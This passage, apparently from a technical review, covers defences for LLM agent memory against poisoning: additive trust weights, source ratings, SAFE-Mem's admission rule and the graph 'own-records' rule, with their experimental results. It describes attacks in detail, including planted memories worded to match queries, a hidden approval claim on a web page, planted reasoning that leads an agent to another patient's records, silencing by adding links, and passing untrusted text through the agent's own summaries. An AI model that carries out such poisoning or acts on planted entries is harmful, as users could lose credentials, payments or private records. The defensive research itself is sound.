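A system that can't judge whether an entry is true may still know how it arrived. The system in *Utility Under Attack* gives every entry a trust label based on its channel. Text from web pages, tools and other agents is untrusted, whereas the user's own turns are at least "internal". The search then ranks its candidates by

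$$S(q,e) = w_s\,m(q,e) + w_t\,\tau(e) + w_u\,u(e) + w_a\,a(e) + w_p\,p(e)$$

Here *m* is the match score and τ is the trust value. The trust value is 0 for untrusted entries, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system entries. The other terms reflect how useful the entry has been, its age and further details about its source.

Suppose a planted entry *p* is untrusted, a genuine entry *g* is internal, and the remaining terms are equal. The planted entry ranks higher when

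$$m(q,p) - m(q,g) > \frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

The trust term therefore gives the planted entry a fixed disadvantage in score, which the attacker can offset with a better match. Trust can outweigh a small advantage in match, but it can't rule an entry out unless the trust term's weight is so large that no match could compensate.

With the system's default weights, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for match, the margin was 0.175. The fabricated memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them match scores about 0.32 higher than those of the genuine evidence, more than the trust term could offset. Accuracy was 30.0% with the trust term off and 31.7% with it on, a difference of two questions out of 120. With the trust term on, a fabricated memory ranked first for 87% of questions instead of all of them, but fabricated memories still made up a fifth of the text the model received.

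A newly planted entry would need an even smaller lead in match if its age also raised its score.

Raising the weight of trust to 0.35 and lowering that of match to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%, and a fabricated memory ranked first for only 2% of questions. But in this experiment every untrusted entry was malicious, so the label alone was enough to identify the malicious entries. The researcher therefore built two more versions of the memory.

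| Version of the memory | Trust term off | Trust weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted entries, plus many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% correct | 70.0% correct |
| No planted entries, but the genuine evidence is untrusted | 85.8% correct | 4.2% correct |

In the first version, the harmless untrusted entries never contained the answer, so removing them also removed distractions. The 70.0% is therefore optimistic. In the second version, the search didn't return the evidence for any question, and the agent usually said it didn't know. An attacker could exploit this by getting a genuine source labelled as untrusted, which would make its contents impossible to retrieve.

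Planted entries still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text in the main experiment, or about 1.3 of the 15 entries per question, although the paper describes the higher weight as a hard exclusion filter. To be retrieved, a planted entry only has to displace the fifteenth result, which matches the question less well than the best evidence does. The trust penalty is the same for every untrusted entry, so the ones still retrieved are those that match the question best. An attacker can word entries to match the question, while honest outside sources usually can't anticipate it.

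*Utility Under Attack* proposes, but doesn't implement, a cap on the number of places that untrusted entries may occupy. This would be a version of the reserved places discussed earlier, with entries divided by trust. It would keep some genuine outside evidence in the results if no other untrusted entries matched the query better. But in an attack like the one in the experiment, the three planted entries could fill three untrusted places by themselves.

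### Multiplying the match by a source rating

A system can multiply the match by a rating of the source instead of adding a trust term. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the formula

$$S(q,e) = m(q,e)\,\lambda(e)$$

on 120 health documents. They set λ to 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A perfect match from an AI-generated document scores only 0.30, so a peer-reviewed document with a match of 0.32 ranks above it.

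This penalty had little effect, although it looks much stronger than the additive term. Ten of the documents contained misleading medical claims and carried low-rated source labels. Over ten queries, they took 16 of the 50 top-five places (32%) without the ratings and 14 (28%) with them. Their share fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The researchers did no significance test, and a difference of two places could easily be due to chance.

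For the two queries that got worse, a step meant to keep planted documents out promoted some of them. The system fetched 15 candidates and used the ratings to choose five, so at least one misleading document for each of these queries rose from below the cutoff to above it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the ratings had pushed out harmless documents with low ratings. For instance, a misleading user-generated document gains on a harmless AI-generated one because its rating is a third higher.

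The ratings helped more with ordinary relevance, raising the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The results also depend on honest labels, since an attacker who can label a document as peer-reviewed can get it the highest rating.

### Deciding which entries may compete

A search can filter entries by provenance before ranking them, instead of using provenance as a factor in the ranking. SAFE-Mem, the system described by Li and colleagues, excludes any entry that came from the wrong source for a given request, so neither a close match nor a boost can get that entry into the results.

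The right source depends on what the user is asking. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a review of password managers, and a hidden line on the page claims that her team has approved one of the products. The page is a good source for what the review said, but not for what her team has decided. SAFE-Mem sorts claims into five kinds, ordered by how much of the agent's behaviour they can determine.

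| Kind of claim | What it settles | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What some source said | Anyone, including a web page |
| Attribute | A fact about a person or thing | The user, or another speaker about themselves |
| Preference | A choice the agent makes for the user | The user |
| Rule | How the agent acts on every matching occasion | The user |
| Permission | What the agent may do, or whom it may believe | The user |

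Each stored claim has a kind κ and an authority α, the highest kind that its source can establish. The claim counts as the lower of the two, λ = min(κ, α). A language model then reads the request alone and decides which kind of claim, *u*(*q*), an answer needs. An entry is a candidate only if

$$\lambda(e) \ge u(q)$$

and, for anything above a description, only if its authority covers the person the request concerns. The system then retrieves the candidates that match best.

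The hidden line on the review page is a claim that the team has given its approval. That is a permission, but the page can establish only a description. When the user later asks which password manager to roll out, the answer calls for a preference, so the line isn't eligible. Repeating it on a hundred pages wouldn't change that. The user can still raise a claim's authority by explicitly asking the assistant to remember it.

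In the test on 2,999 attack cases, SAFE-Mem reduced the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, the system still stored the attacker's memory in 57.6% of cases but retrieved it for the targeted request in only 2.8%.

Returning more results barely changed this. When the number of claims retrieved rose from 2 to 8, attack success with GPT-4o-mini went from 6.2% to 6.4%. It stayed between 6.2% and 7.1% across all the settings tested, which also varied the number of passages in speakers' own words. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, corruption rose with *k*. Returning more results helps an attacker only if planted entries can compete for the added places.

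The researchers also switched off the admission rule and kept the rest of the system, which stores claims and original sentences in a graph. The results with GPT-4o-mini are relevant to whether better retrieval increases exposure to planted memories.

| Memory | Attack success | Accuracy on LoCoMo, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | 49.8% | 39.5% |
| SAFE-Mem without its admission rule | 62.3% | 58.4% |
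| SAFE-Mem | 6.2% | 54.6% |

Without the rule, the better memory was also more exposed. Exposure fell by nine-tenths when the rule was applied, and the memory kept most of its gain in accuracy. The version without the rule also gave the model original sentences from outside documents and removed the labels that tell it how far to rely on each entry, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The result still fits the earlier section's narrower claim that exposure depends on how well a search separates planted entries from genuine ones.

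TMA-NM, another system in the test, used a much cruder provenance rule and withheld everything derived from outside content. It was about as hard to attack as SAFE-Mem, but with either GPT model, it recalled only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked the agent to remember, compared with about 86% for SAFE-Mem. Users often made such requests while the agent was reading something, and TMA-NM discarded the request along with the document.

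Labelling doubtful entries protected less well than withholding them. When SAFE-Mem passed inadmissible claims to the model but marked them as mere descriptions, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy on LoCoMo improved by about three points. These results support the earlier doubt about relying on labels for promoted entries, particularly with weaker models.

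SAFE-Mem's weak point is the step where a model decides what kind of claim a request needs. If the model wrongly decides that a description is enough, any web page qualifies. GPT-4o-mini made that decision for 44% of the requests targeted by attacks that try to steal passwords or other credentials, and GPT-5.6-terra made it for none. On a sample of requests labelled by people, GPT-4o-mini matched the labels on whether a description was enough 85% of the time, and GPT-5.6-terra matched them 94% of the time. The attacker can't influence this step directly, because the model reads only the user's request. Rewriting the planted text to imitate the user, or to claim that the user had asked the agent to remember it, changed the success rate by at most 1.4 points.

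The rule also has a drawback that these tests may understate. If a fact about the user appears only in an email from somebody else, SAFE-Mem can't use it to answer a question that needs an attribute of the user. The additive trust term failed completely when the genuine evidence came from untrusted sources, and SAFE-Mem would fail in the same way on such questions. It does keep the email available for questions about what the email said.

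A further test used an agent that answers questions about patient records using a memory shared by several users. One user planted reasoning that led the agent to another patient's records. Under SAFE-Mem, the planted entries still led the agent to write code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but a second check stopped all of that code from running. This check looks at where the identifiers in each tool call came from, and it refused these calls because the patient number came only from another user's entries. When the researchers stopped checking whose authority an entry carried, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

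### Limiting what a writer's links can do

SAFE-Mem ranks candidates by match, so a writer can't raise a candidate's rank by adding links. In a graph memory that ranks by links, checking each record isn't enough, because an attacker's links can change which genuine records the search returns. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* proposes the own-records rule, under which a search on behalf of one party counts a link added by another party only if the link touches a record that the other party wrote.

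In the earlier payment example, the search would ignore the compromised agent's links because the agent hadn't written the passage they led to. If the agent had written a passage and linked it to the seeds, the links would count, but they could affect scores only through a record that bears the agent's name.

Personalised PageRank needs two further changes, because its random walk also restarts at records that match the query. First, a walk that restarts at another party's record ends there. Otherwise, a writer's matching record could pass its score on to its neighbours. Second, only passages from the victim, parties the victim trusts and the system itself receive a share of an entity's restart weight. HippoRAG2 divides this weight among the passages that mention the entity, so a writer could otherwise dilute the victim's share by mentioning the entity many times.

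The rule comes with a mathematical bound. Let *A* be the writer's own records that touch a link they added or changed, and let ω and ω′ be the scores before and after the change, counting only walks that restart outside the writer's records. If the restart weights elsewhere stay the same, the scores of everyone else's records change by at most

$$\lVert \omega' - \omega \rVert_1 \le \frac{2}{\alpha}\bigl(\omega(A) + \omega'(A)\bigr)$$

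A writer can disturb other people's records only in proportion to the score of their own records. A writer whose links touch none of their own records can't disturb the search at all. With α = 0.5, HippoRAG2's setting, the constant of proportionality is 4.

The bound allows considerable influence in practice. Suppose the last record admitted scores 0.00076 more than the first one left out, and the results contain nothing by the writer. To change the selection without appearing in it, the writer's records need a combined score, before and after, of at least a quarter of that gap, or 0.00019. In a conversation between two people, each speaker's records probably score much more than that for many queries. The bound identifies where any remaining influence must come from, but measuring its size requires experiments.

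The researchers tested the rule on the same two-person conversations as the share cap. The table compares the rule with other defences, including a provenance gate that runs after the search. The gate drops all selected records within a given number of links of a suspect link, then replaces them with records from further down the ranking.

| Defence | Correct records found, no attack | Correct record in the top five, heavy links to a wrong record |
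|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Refuse everything the other speaker writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Keep the other speaker's records, remove their links | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Gate, one link away | 21.0% | 54.2% |
| Gate, two links away | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

The rule did not measurably hurt performance here, as the 0.1-point difference in its favour is well within the margin of error. Under attack, the rule did almost as well as deleting exactly the attacker's links (59.1%). Refusing the other speaker's writing, or removing their links, did more damage than the attack.

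The wider gate did far worse than no defence, even though in the attack tests the researchers gave it the exact list of the attacker's links. Those links start at the seeds of the victim's query, and the records that answer the query are usually close to those seeds, so a gate that discards everything nearby also discards the answer. The attacker can in effect choose which records the gate removes by choosing where to attach the links. The narrower gate, which drops only the record at the end of the link, undid about half of the damage from this attack but did nothing against links that pointed to entities.

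The rule can lower recall. On question sets whose passages the researchers divided between two writers, recall fell by up to 2.2 points when the split was random and by up to 3.2 points when the other party had written the first passage needed for each question. Some useful paths in these tests ran through links between entities. Such links touch nobody's records, and the rule ignores them when another party added them. A looser filter would keep some of those links, but the paper proves that the guarantee fails for any filter that judges each link by its writer and endpoints and counts a link that touches none of its writer's records.

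In the tests where agents made payments, the rule prevented all 36 transfers that the attacker's links had misdirected. The extra search took about 0.05 seconds per query.

Under the rule, a writer can still promote their own planted entry, because links that involve the writer's own records still count. An attacker can therefore connect a false statement to a well-chosen entity, much as *ShadowMerge* does. When the attacker could supply only text, four correct answers still became wrong under the rule, and in each case the model had received one of the attacker's passages. The rule makes the attacker's influence visible, but the system then needs a check such as SAFE-Mem's to decide whether the entry may be used, and no experiment combined the rule with that kind of check.

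### An attacker who knows the rule

An attacker who knows the own-records rule can draw score away from the victim's records by attaching many new records of their own to the seeds of a query. Part of the score that would have reached genuine records then goes to the new ones and back to the seeds. *Selection Integrity* calls this silencing. The attacker can't choose which record rises, but the correct one may drop out of the results.

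On the conversation memories, silencing could remove the correct record for at most 9.7% of queries, and reaching that limit took thousands of added records, more than the conversation itself contained. For about three-quarters of those queries, the results also included something the attacker had written earlier, which a check on individual records could detect. The correct record disappeared without that sign on 2.4% of queries. When the attacker used up to 1,024 records and chose the best entities to attach them to for each query, that figure rose to 9.5%.

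The researchers used a separate set of 200 questions to test an attacker who could add only text. At the largest amount of text tested, the selection still changed on 16 questions (8.0%) without including any of the attacker's passages. None of the 16 lost its correct record. Filtering links alone had worked worse than no defence when the attacker added several passages per seed, because the text still affected where the random walk restarted. The researchers added the two further changes after seeing this attack on a different set of 200 questions, so the 8.0% is a fair estimate for this attacker but not for one who designs text around the final version.

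No rule of this kind can remove silencing completely without cutting the links between a writer's records and the entities they mention, and the victim needs those links to find useful information. Capping the weight each writer may attach to a seed would make silencing less severe, but the earlier test of a share cap suggests that this would also reduce recall somewhat.

### When the record of the writer is wrong

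All of these defences depend on a correct record of who wrote what. If an agent summarises an attacker's web page and saves the summary under its own name or the user's, the own-records rule treats the attacker's words as the user's and gives no protection. The rule also doesn't help when every entry in a memory has the same recorded writer.

Systems that track sources try to keep the source label attached each time an entry is rewritten. SAFE-Mem gives a claim the lowest authority of any text in the model's context when it extracted the claim, so a summary that combines a user's message with a web page is treated as a web page unless the user asked the agent to keep it. *ClawMMU* (2026) checks such labels when content enters the model's context, when the agent stores it, when the agent loads it again, and when it leads to an action. If the operator stops trusting an invoice after the agent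 has summarized it, the check on loading prevents the agent from relying on that summary.

An entry can also get a higher trust label without forgery. *Utility Under Attack* cites Yedidel Louck, who designed TMA-NM, as arguing that an attacker can pass untrusted text through the agent's own summary or a trusted tool that repeats it, or make sources appear to agree. In SAFE-Mem, if a user agrees to an assistant's suggestion to remember a page's recommendation, that recommendation gains the user's own authority.

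Trusted writers cause a similar problem. The own-records rule lets a user treat another party as if it were the user, which is useful for an agent that tidies up a shared memory. If an attacker compromises that agent, the bound no longer limits its links. The bound also applies to each identity separately, so an attacker with several accounts can weaken it, just as they can weaken the share cap.
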